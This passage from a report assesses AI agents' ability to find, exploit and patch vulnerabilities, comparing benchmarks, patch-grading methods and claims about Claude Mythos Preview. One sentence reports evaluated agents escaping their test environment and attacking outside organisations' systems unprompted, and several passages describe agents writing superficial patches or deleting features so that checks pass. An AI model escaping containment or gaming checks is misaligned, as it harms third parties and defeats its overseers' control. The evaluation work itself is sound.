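wolfSSL (2026), the maker of an encryption library, describes a similar turn. It thinks the flood of bogus reports peaked around the middle of 2025, and it noticed more real vulnerabilities from that autumn. Three successive releases then had 8, 15 and 22 CVEs. Lbath and colleagues give the confirmed share at wolfSSL as 97%, from a company post about an Anthropic security initiative. That figure probably covers reports that somebody had already checked, while curl's 5% covers whatever strangers sent.

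The confirmed share also depends on the definition of success. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 findings from an AI scan of curl. The maintainers considered five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scan's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for problems worth fixing. A team that wants to improve its code may well prefer the second figure, but "91% correct" would mislead readers who assumed it counted only vulnerabilities.

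### Five tests for a patch

A program often crashes in a different part of the code from the mistake that caused the crash. In one example from *RootSink* (2026), a collection of such crashes, a program crashes while copying data because an earlier check is faulty. A patch that only guards the copy will stop the crash but leave the faulty check in place.

Graders can ask for progressively more:

| Test | What can still be wrong |
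|---|---|
| The original input no longer crashes the program | A slightly different input may still do so |
| The project's existing tests also pass | They may not cover the code that changed |
| No known route to the flaw still works | The patch may also block valid input |
| Valid input gives the intended results | The code may be hard to maintain or unlike the rest of the project |
| The maintainer accepts the patch | The maintainer may have missed something |

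A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows why the third test is necessary. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should pack them into a single list. In one case it miscounted and did not pack them, so the part that runs the instructions treated an ordinary value as a list and read the wrong memory.

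The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check where the program had crashed, which stopped that crash. But the translator still produced bad instructions, and a similar operation on a different type of data still triggered the flaw. If the first argument was a list, the program passed the new check and silently used the wrong values.

A patch can also fix the flaw but break something else. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of values between two endpoints, and `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the code mistook the empty list for text. One possible patch raises an error unless both endpoints are text. That stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should work because PHP is meant to convert the text '0' into a number. The official fix keeps this conversion, and the developers added a test for it.

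A patch may also fail to fix the flaw even if a maintainer accepts it. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 4,080 security fixes, done long before agents wrote them, which found that about 7% had not fully removed the vulnerability.

### How far stricter grading lowers the scores

A practical way to grade patches more strictly is to run the tests that developers added with their own fix. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects, each with such tests. They gave three Claude models a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but withheld the developers' new tests.

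| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches (32.7%) failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests caught few bad patches, since even the weakest model's patches passed nearly all of these tests. CyberGym-E2E's patching scores of up to 87% are based on whether the crash stops and the existing tests pass, so they may include many patches that would fail stricter grading.

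Le and colleagues report an improvement of 17 percentage points on the new tests from the oldest model to the newest, compared with 12.5 points for stopping crashes. Yet they describe the improvement on the new tests as marginal.

The set-up also affected the crash score more than the stricter score. When Sonnet 4.0 received the instructions for building and testing, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of its patches that passed the new tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more of the 25 cases. For Go programs, giving the agent readable code that triggered the flaw raised the crash score from 69% to 95% and the stricter score from 42% to 48%.

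Developers' tests can reject good patches too. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that such tests may encode the developers' preferred way of fixing the flaw, so a patch that fixes it another way can fail. In one of Le and colleagues' trial runs, an agent wrote a correct fix and added its own test to a file that the developers' tests also changed. The two sets of changes clashed, and the grader recorded a failure. Le and colleagues changed their procedure to prevent this, but the 39% of cases in which Opus 4.7 failed the new tests may still include correct patches. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues likewise warn that an overly strict checker penalises correct patches.

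In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this problem by comparing what the patched programs do. They used a fuzzer to generate many inputs related to the original crash, and many harmless ones. A patch had to stop all the crashes, produce the same results as a carefully checked reference fix on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. They ran 11 agents on 213 tasks, four of which are shown here.

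| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops the related crashes too | Preserves behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash and 45.3% passed every check, so the lenient rule of counting any patch that stopped the crash inflated the score by a factor of 1.83. It also distorted the ranking. GPT-5 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by 18 points under the lenient rule, but the two were about level under strict grading.

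GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed a later grading step. Of these, 41 added a check near the crash and left other routes to the flaw open. Other agents sometimes deleted the code that crashed. In nDPI, a network analysis library, one agent removed the whole feature that extracts details of encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

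Shen and colleagues deliberately made these tasks harder than average. They chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions that were active when the program crashed, so an agent could not find the cause just by reading the crash report. They also moved old flaws into newer code and rewrote the surrounding lines to make memorised patches useless. On an older benchmark without these changes, about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' fixes. Some of that resemblance may not come from memorisation, because there are few sensible ways to write a short fix.

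Shen and colleagues manually reviewed the patches that the strict grader had accepted and found that about 7% still left part of the cause unfixed.

### FLAWED: two models and six complex flaws

The password manager company 1Password got worse results. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail in Linux and flaws in Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose recent flaws, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and only ones whose official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

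In some runs a model had one try, in others it could check and revise its patch, and in others it could explore freely. The researchers used nine prompts for each flaw, written in different styles. The prompts also varied in accuracy, because developers often pass on a wrong diagnosis. The models made 20 attempts in each condition and wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

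1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The first figure rose to 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and fell to 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. It also varied considerably between the six flaws.

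More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a flaw that let an attacker's text reach a component that runs it as code. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted one. Both models often just neutralised certain characters in the text instead, which stopped the known attack but might not stop one written differently.

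The grading was unreliable. Both models graded every patch, including their own, and the researchers averaged the two grades. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique by flyingpenguin, cites the full paper as reporting that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. It also quotes a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, far above the 31% in 1Password's account, so it seems clear that wrong guidance does harm, but not how much.

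For Copy Fail, the official Linux fix that the graders used as their reference contained an off-by-one mistake, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced this mistake in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them. For the Chrome flaw, the graders also accepted many patches that moved the problem elsewhere. These known errors made the 26% too high. However, the Linux maintainers had accepted a fix with the same mistake, so the 248 Copy Fail patches might have passed the strictest test in the earlier table.

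The study did not test human developers under the same conditions, so it cannot show whether 26% is worse than people would do. 1Password later acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce.

### Fixes that maintainers kept

Other evidence suggests that agents write many good patches. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues. CodeMender tests whether its patches address the cause without breaking anything else, and forwards only those that pass. The 72 fixes show that it could do work maintainers wanted, but not how often it succeeds.

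OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the company's Defense Factory as an automated operation that continuously finds, confirms and fixes vulnerabilities in its own systems. OpenAI also mobilised more than 250 people for a recent security sprint that used its latest models for the same work. Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, or about one in 190.

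The gap between 0.53% and FLAWED's 53.9% comes partly from the choice of cases. FLAWED covers six flaws with complicated fixes, whereas the median patch in CyberGym-E2E changes seven lines in one file. A company fixing everything its scanner finds will probably have many of these simpler flaws. Agents also did much better on CWE-bench, despite its strict grading. Opus 5.5 scored 67%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% of its attempts, at four cents per attempt.

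Review also removes bad patches before anyone can roll them back. FLAWED counts every patch a model wrote, but the rollback rate covers only those that OpenAI adopted. Review is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Suppose 59% of an agent's patches are sound, as in the best result on PatchBench, and reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones. The reviewers would have to reject 99.3% of the unsound patches for only 0.53% of the accepted ones to be unsound. If 95% of the agent's patches were sound, rejecting 90% of the unsound ones would be enough.

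The low rollback rate is good evidence that the fixes rarely broke OpenAI's systems, but weaker evidence that they closed every flaw completely. Engineers usually undo a change because something has visibly stopped working. A patch that leaves another way to exploit the flaw doesn't cause that kind of problem, so it may stay in place until somebody finds the remaining hole.

At FLAWED's average rate of 26%, a model would need about four attempts per clean fix. An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so a clean fix would cost roughly $8 to $11, plus the cost of identifying which attempt was clean. Identifying clean fixes is hard to automate, as 1Password's own graders showed. When 1Password asked Anthropic for comment, Anthropic said that checking patches had fallen behind writing them. It recommended running the patched program instead of only inspecting the code, and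 keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

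## Claude Mythos Preview: one announcement checked from several sides

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company thought a general release would be too dangerous, so it instead offered the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software (Anthropic, 2026). Some security experts dismissed the announcement as marketing. Since then, a government institute, security firms and software maintainers have tested the model or checked its findings. Their results show how far each of the five differences applied: easier problems, a stronger system, steering, selective reporting and lenient grading.

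### The April demonstrations

Carlini and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's technical account, illustrated the announcement with flaws that had survived for many years in heavily tested software.

| Program | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Search that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Crash any machine that answers ordinary network connections | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
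| FFmpeg | 16 years | Write a few bytes in the wrong place | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Take full control of a file server from anywhere on the internet | Several hours, hundreds of files |

All three searches used the same simple scaffold that Anthropic had used with older models, and each copy of the model focused on a different file. For FreeBSD, the researchers also asked for exploits to help them decide which flaws were most serious, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked.

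The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search cost up to 400 times as much, though it also produced several dozen other findings. The runs concentrated on different files, so most of them probably didn't cover the faulty code, and Anthropic does not say how many did. The results therefore don't show that the model had a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

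Anthropic also said it had found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the usual scale. It could describe very few of them because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of its findings. For some, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly write a second document with the same hash, so Anthropic can later prove that it already had a given report in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hash proves nothing about the report's contents until Anthropic releases the report.

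### Simulated attacks at the AI Security Institute

AISI tested the model on systems prepared for testing, so its results measure general hacking skill rather than the ability to find unknown flaws in real software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Before April 2025, no model could complete tasks at this level.

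A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In May, AISI added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
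| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not stated |

The choice of measure affects how large the improvement over Opus 4.6 looks. Mythos Preview completed an attack that Opus 4.6 never completed, but on average it got only six steps further.

The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed this test, but it got stuck in the office network, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

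These networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI has placed vulnerabilities along a route to the goal. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

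### How hard the problems were

In AISLE's experiments, small models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when shown the function containing it. Mythos Preview had to find that flaw among hundreds of files, so AISLE's results do not show that Anthropic's examples were easy.

Writing the FreeBSD exploit was easier than the result suggests. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw and its exploit relatively straightforward, and explain that the usual protections against this type of flaw did not apply to that part of FreeBSD.

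Linux was harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found several flaws in it that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write exploits, some combining up to four vulnerabilities, that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Separately, it found a flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic reported these failures in the same post as the successes, although they are less memorable than the FreeBSD exploit.

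Some of Mythos Preview's answers may also have come from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit Linux vulnerabilities that were already public, it referred to published explanations in a few cases. This was one reason they emphasised zero-days, which could not have been in the training data.

Easier problems therefore explain little of Anthropic's evidence that the model can find flaws. They partly explain the FreeBSD exploit, and they limit how far AISI's results apply to real networks.

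### A better model or a larger budget

Carlini and colleagues report two comparisons that help to separate the model's skill from the money spent on running it.

In the first, Anthropic's researchers repeated the Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. The difference is too large to be luck, and the comparison is fair because both models attacked the same test version of the browser. That version was weakened, so neither result applies to an ordinary copy of Firefox.

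The second comparison uses roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Each model runs once on each of about 7,000 places where data enters these programs. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, which gives an attacker complete control over what the program does next.

| Model | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
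| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many minor crashes as the older models, and it reached the top tier ten times, which they never did. This suggests that it had improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The test is Anthropic's own. Spending may also have differed despite the equal number of runs, because one model may use more tokens per run or cost more per token.

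Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public evidence. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, yet had been released publicly without causing a disaster. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked similar. Some testers, including AISI in its first evaluation, had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Their results were accurate for that checkpoint but understated the model Anthropic had announced. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy, so both models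 scored close to the maximum. On harder tests such as ExploitBench, the April version did much better than GPT-5.5.

It is harder to tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at this than other models. XBOW got a different result when it tested the model with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the source code. The practical value depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 had missed. A 42% reduction in missed flaws would raise the share found to 71% if Opus 4.6 had found half of them, but only from 90% to about 94% if it had found most of them.

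The partners' results are more dramatic, but they don't show how much was due to the model's skill and how much to spending. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free model use for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme.

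Other developers soon caught up in writing exploits. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 14% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic had reason to publicise this result, since it had predicted in April that other developers would soon have similar models.

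GLM-5.3 did not exist in April, so its score is not evidence that Mythos Preview offered nothing new then. The score does suggest that any lead Mythos Preview had over open-weight models in writing exploits lasted only about five months, which fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. The April examples showed that Mythos Preview could write complete exploits by itself, but it succeeded only 14% of the time in this test.

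### What people contributed

Humans did little during the searches that Anthropic presented in April. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody helped the model find or exploit the FreeBSD flaw after the initial request. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the newer model did this task without the expert help that Opus 4.6 had received.

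Before the searches, the researchers chose which projects to scan and decided to concentrate on memory errors, partly because their team had experience with these and partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. These choices made the work easier, but they don't reveal where any particular flaw is, and someone could reuse them on other C or C++ projects.

Experts contributed more to some of the browser exploits. Mythos Preview found the vulnerabilities and wrote the first exploits without help, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. In one case, the resulting attack let a web page take control of a visitor's operating system. That attack therefore shows what the model and specialists could do together.

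Carlini and colleagues also describe engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This is some evidence that users do not need to be experts, but Carlini and colleagues do not report how many engineers tried this or how often it worked.

Project Glasswing's partners have their own specialists, and some built scaffolds and wrote instructions for the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes these tools and offers them to other customers. A small company that uses the model without such tools or staff should not expect the same results. The published figures do not show how much of the partners' success came from their specialists and tools.

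### Which results Anthropic could show

Anthropic chose its examples because they were interesting, but it could choose only from the small share of vulnerabilities that maintainers had already fixed. Publishing an unpatched one would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest. If so, this selection made the model look weaker, whereas selecting examples usually makes a model look stronger. Outsiders could not check that claim in April because the other exploits were secret.

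Anthropic explained in full how it selected one set of exploits to write up. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, and it picked out 40 as potentially exploitable. It successfully exploited more than half of these. From these 20-plus successes, the researchers wrote up the two they thought best demonstrated the model's abilities.

There is much less information about the search for new flaws. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, but its update does not report how many yielded nothing serious or how many runs each project received.

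curl provides a result from a project outside Anthropic's set of examples. Stenberg, its lead developer, had accepted an offer of access to the model, but after a delay somebody else ran the scan and sent him a report. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what his team made of it. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team agreed with one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not consider vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

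Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that Mythos found more or subtler problems than earlier AI tools. He added that curl was only one project, that Mythos might do better elsewhere, and that all modern models were now good at finding security flaws. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs, so the easier flaws were gone by the time Mythos was run on the code.

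Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl, but many flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. AISLE's system had found six of them, including one that dated from 2001. Mythos's scan missed most of the 18 unless they were very recent, even if the flaw it reported is among them.

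This comparison is unfair to Mythos in one respect, because the later flaws came from a community effort, while Stenberg describes a single scan. The scan also seems to have differed from Anthropic's method. In the report, a person directed several copies of the model as they read files, then checked each suspected flaw against the source code, whereas Anthropic's scaffold has the model run the program to test suspected flaws. The curl result shows that one scan with Mythos can miss many real flaws, but it is weak evidence about what the model would find with more runs or a different scaffold.

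### Correct reports, severe flaws and fixes

Anthropic had far more findings than it could check. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the high or critical ones and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. Six outside security firms did nearly all of the reviewing, and Anthropic did the rest.

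This is strong evidence that most of the model's serious-looking reports are correct, because the sample is large and the reviewers reproduced the flaws instead of just reading the model's explanations. But the 90.6% does not cover the 16,817 findings that the model rated less severe. Anthropic also does not say in its update how it chose which of the 6,202 to check first.

The result for curl is much worse, with one correct report in five. If each report had a 90.6% chance of being right, the chance of getting at most one right out of five would be less than one in 2,000, so bad luck does not plausibly explain the result. Part of the difference probably arises because curl has few flaws left, which lowers any tool's precision. The definition of success also matters, since Epoch AI counts all four rejected reports as false alarms, while Stenberg separates out the one that identified a real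 but ordinary bug.

Carlini and colleagues use an even broader definition of true positives, counting all 112 of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports although only 22 were vulnerabilities.

The model's severity ratings look less reliable than its ability to recognise a real flaw. In April, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger May sample, the model had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical, but reviewers confirmed that rating for only 1,094, or 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared the model's ratings with those of the programs' maintainers, using findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The three samples differ, so the figures do not show a steady decline.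 But they suggest that readers should discount Anthropic's early claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities, which relied mostly on the model's own ratings. Anthropic did so itself in May, when it estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings would prove to be high or critical.

By then, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier found this low rate suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic said the rate was low because many reports were still within the 90 days that it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

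Almost five months after the launch, Garrity found that progress was still slow. Anthropic's total had grown to 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed, and questioned whether over 90% of the findings could be correct.

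The withdrawals do not settle that question. They make up 9% of the ledger, close to the error rate the reviewers had found in May. However, another 2,096 findings sent to maintainers had no confirmed fix, and Anthropic might still withdraw some of those. Anthropic had also sent over 1,000 reports without checking them first, at the request of some maintainers, so a human may never have reviewed some of the withdrawn findings.

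A low number of fixes is also weak evidence that the findings are wrong. Companies that scan their own code can act much faster than volunteers who receive reports from outside. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its vulnerabilities, and customers of an Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects are therefore more likely to be progressing slowly because maintainers lack time than because there are few real flaws to fix.

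## How to grade a claim and design a fair test

Published claims about language models' security skill differ in the tasks they cover, the amount of human help, and the standard of proof, so it is hard to say how far Mythos Preview's results go beyond those of the GPT-4 agent from 2024. Lbath and colleagues built a framework for such comparisons that grades four tasks separately. Discovery means reporting real flaws without being pointed to them. Validation means confirming or rejecting a suspected flaw and, if it is real, producing an input or exploit that proves it. The other two tasks are writing a patch and checking whether a patch is correct.

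### Autonomy, correctness, access and evidence

The autonomy scale follows the levels of driving automation, which depend on what the driver still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What a human still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Plans the task |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Sets up each target, or helps when the system gets stuck |
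| A4 | Completes the task unaided | Chooses the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | Nothing |

A human who only checks the results afterwards does not lower the level, because somebody has to check them to measure correctness.

Correctness, or precision, is the share of delivered results that hold up when a maintainer or independent reviewer examines them. Most results are wrong at C0 and right at C1. At C2, they are right as often as an expert's. Lbath and colleagues assume this is about 90% when no rate for experts has been published. C3 means expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

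An autonomy level counts only if correctness is C1 or higher. Without this rule, a script that reports every function in a project as vulnerable would earn A4 for discovery, even though a human would still have to find the real flaws among its reports.

The access tier records who can use the system: only its developer (T1), selected partners (T2), anyone who signs up (T3), or anyone who downloads the model's weights (T4). It applies to the scaffold as well as the model, so a public model in a company's private scaffold does not count as public.

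The evidence grade is E1 for a developer's own report, E2 for a report with details that outsiders can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 for results that an independent party has confirmed. A small sample can't establish a level without other supporting evidence. Benchmarks count only as supporting evidence because testers prepare the targets.

### Grading GPT-4 and Mythos Preview

Lbath and colleagues grade a result from Fang and colleagues, whose GPT-4 agent had to exploit 15 vulnerabilities that other people had already found. The task is therefore validation. The agent is A3 because it planned and ran each attack itself, but the researchers had set up every target. It exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) at least once in five attempts, a little short of 90%, so its correctness is C1. The evidence is E2 because outsiders could look up the vulnerabilities, and the tier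 is T1 because the researchers had not released the agent. Lbath and colleagues also mark this as a benchmark result, so it alone cannot show what the agent could do on real software.

The C1 grade depends on counting the best of five attempts. Only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, the grade would be C0 and the autonomy level would not count.

Mythos Preview's task is discovery. The model searched each project without help after the initial prompt, but Anthropic's researchers chose the projects, so the grade is A4 rather than A5. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings were real, which is enough for C2. Experts and fuzzers had examined much of this code for years, which raises the grade to C3. Outside firms did nearly all the checking, so the evidence is E3. Only partners had access, so the tier is T2. Lbath and colleagues date the grade to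 May instead of April because they require evidence of both autonomy and correctness for the same system.

Mythos Preview only just reaches expert precision, with 1,587 of 1,752 findings correct (95% Wilson interval 89% to 92%). If findings also had to be as severe as reported to count as correct, the rate would be 62.4% and the grade C1. XBOW's result on HackerOne is even more sensitive to the definition of "correct". Its 72% earns C1 but would fall to 49%, or C0, if duplicates did not count. Even when a claim earns E3, readers may be unable to check the findings themselves, as Schneier complained when Anthropic withheld the details.

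### What agents had shown by November 2026

Lbath and colleagues combined 128 graded results into a table of what systems can do. For each task and tier, the table shows the highest autonomy level and its correctness, based only on results from real software.

| Task | Developer only | Selected partners | Anyone who signs up | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover a flaw | A5, C1 | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
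| Validate a flaw | A5, C1 | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Write a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A2, C2 |
| Validate a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

Agents had therefore found and validated real vulnerabilities without help and with expert precision at every tier, including with models that anyone can download. The A5 grades come from an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment, then found and exploited others in outside organisations' systems over days to weeks. Nobody had directed them to these targets. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the victims, confirmed the incident, as did the evaluation group METR.

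Agents first patched real flaws unaided in October 2025, four months after first finding them unaided. Their patches reached expert correctness in September 2026, 13 months after their discoveries did. The longer delay may partly reflect how rarely anyone publishes the share of patches that hold up. The expert grade for patching relies on OpenAI's Defense Factory, whose low rollback rate is only weak evidence that its fixes were complete.

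Patch validation is the least measured task, and most of the evidence for it comes from developers' own reports. Without those reports, its grade for publicly available systems falls from A4 to A3.

On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched closed models' scores about eight months later, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 10 months. On real software, open-weight models reached A4 for discovery and validation about ten months after the first system did, and expert precision about 14 months after. The delays on real software are upper limits, because a model may have had the ability for months before anybody published a result.

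### What the grades leave out

Lbath and colleagues grade precision but not recall, so a system can get a high grade by reporting only its highest-confidence findings. The expert grade for open-weight models comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, in which 24 configurations searched the same production code and together found 265 flaws. Three of its results show that precision can be misleading.

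| Model | Reports confirmed | Real flaws found per run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 0813 | 94.5% | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, version 0423 | 73.7% | 69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 85.0% | 121 |

Version 0813 of DeepSeek V4 Pro earns C2 and GLM-5.3 only C1, although in an average run GLM-5.3 found 46% of the 265 known flaws and the DeepSeek model found 19%. A maintainer with little time to check reports might still prefer the DeepSeek model, but someone who wanted to remove as many flaws as possible would choose GLM-5.3.

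The map also depends on what people publish, so it omits abilities that governments or criminals keep secret, and publication bias may make the published precision too high. Leaving out E1 results reduces the number of task and tier combinations that reach A4 or A5 only from 14 to 13 of 16. But many of the remaining results also come from developers, although they include enough detail for others to check them.

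AI agents did most of the grading. Claude models scored each of the 16 combinations twice, and in 83% of comparisons the two runs agreed on whether a system had reached a level. When two of the human authors graded the combinations, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level for only ten of the 16. The authors then stated their rules more clearly and had the agents grade everything again.

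This time, the authors agreed with the agents on the highest level for 15 of the 16. But they were now reviewing the agents' grades instead of starting from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. The grading models also came from Anthropic, whose own model received some of the highest grades. The authors checked every result against its sources, which reduces but does not remove the risk of bias.

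### Splitting a gap into causes

Grades make claims easier to compare, but they do not explain why two results differ. Suppose an old model working unaided solves 10% of the tasks in an evaluation, and a new model steered by an expert later solves 70% of the same tasks in a demonstration. To find out how much of the 60-point gap comes from the model, testers also need to run the old model with the expert and the new model unaided. This is called a crossed design, and Project Naptime's buffer overflow tests used one.

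| | Unaided | Steered |
|---|---|---|
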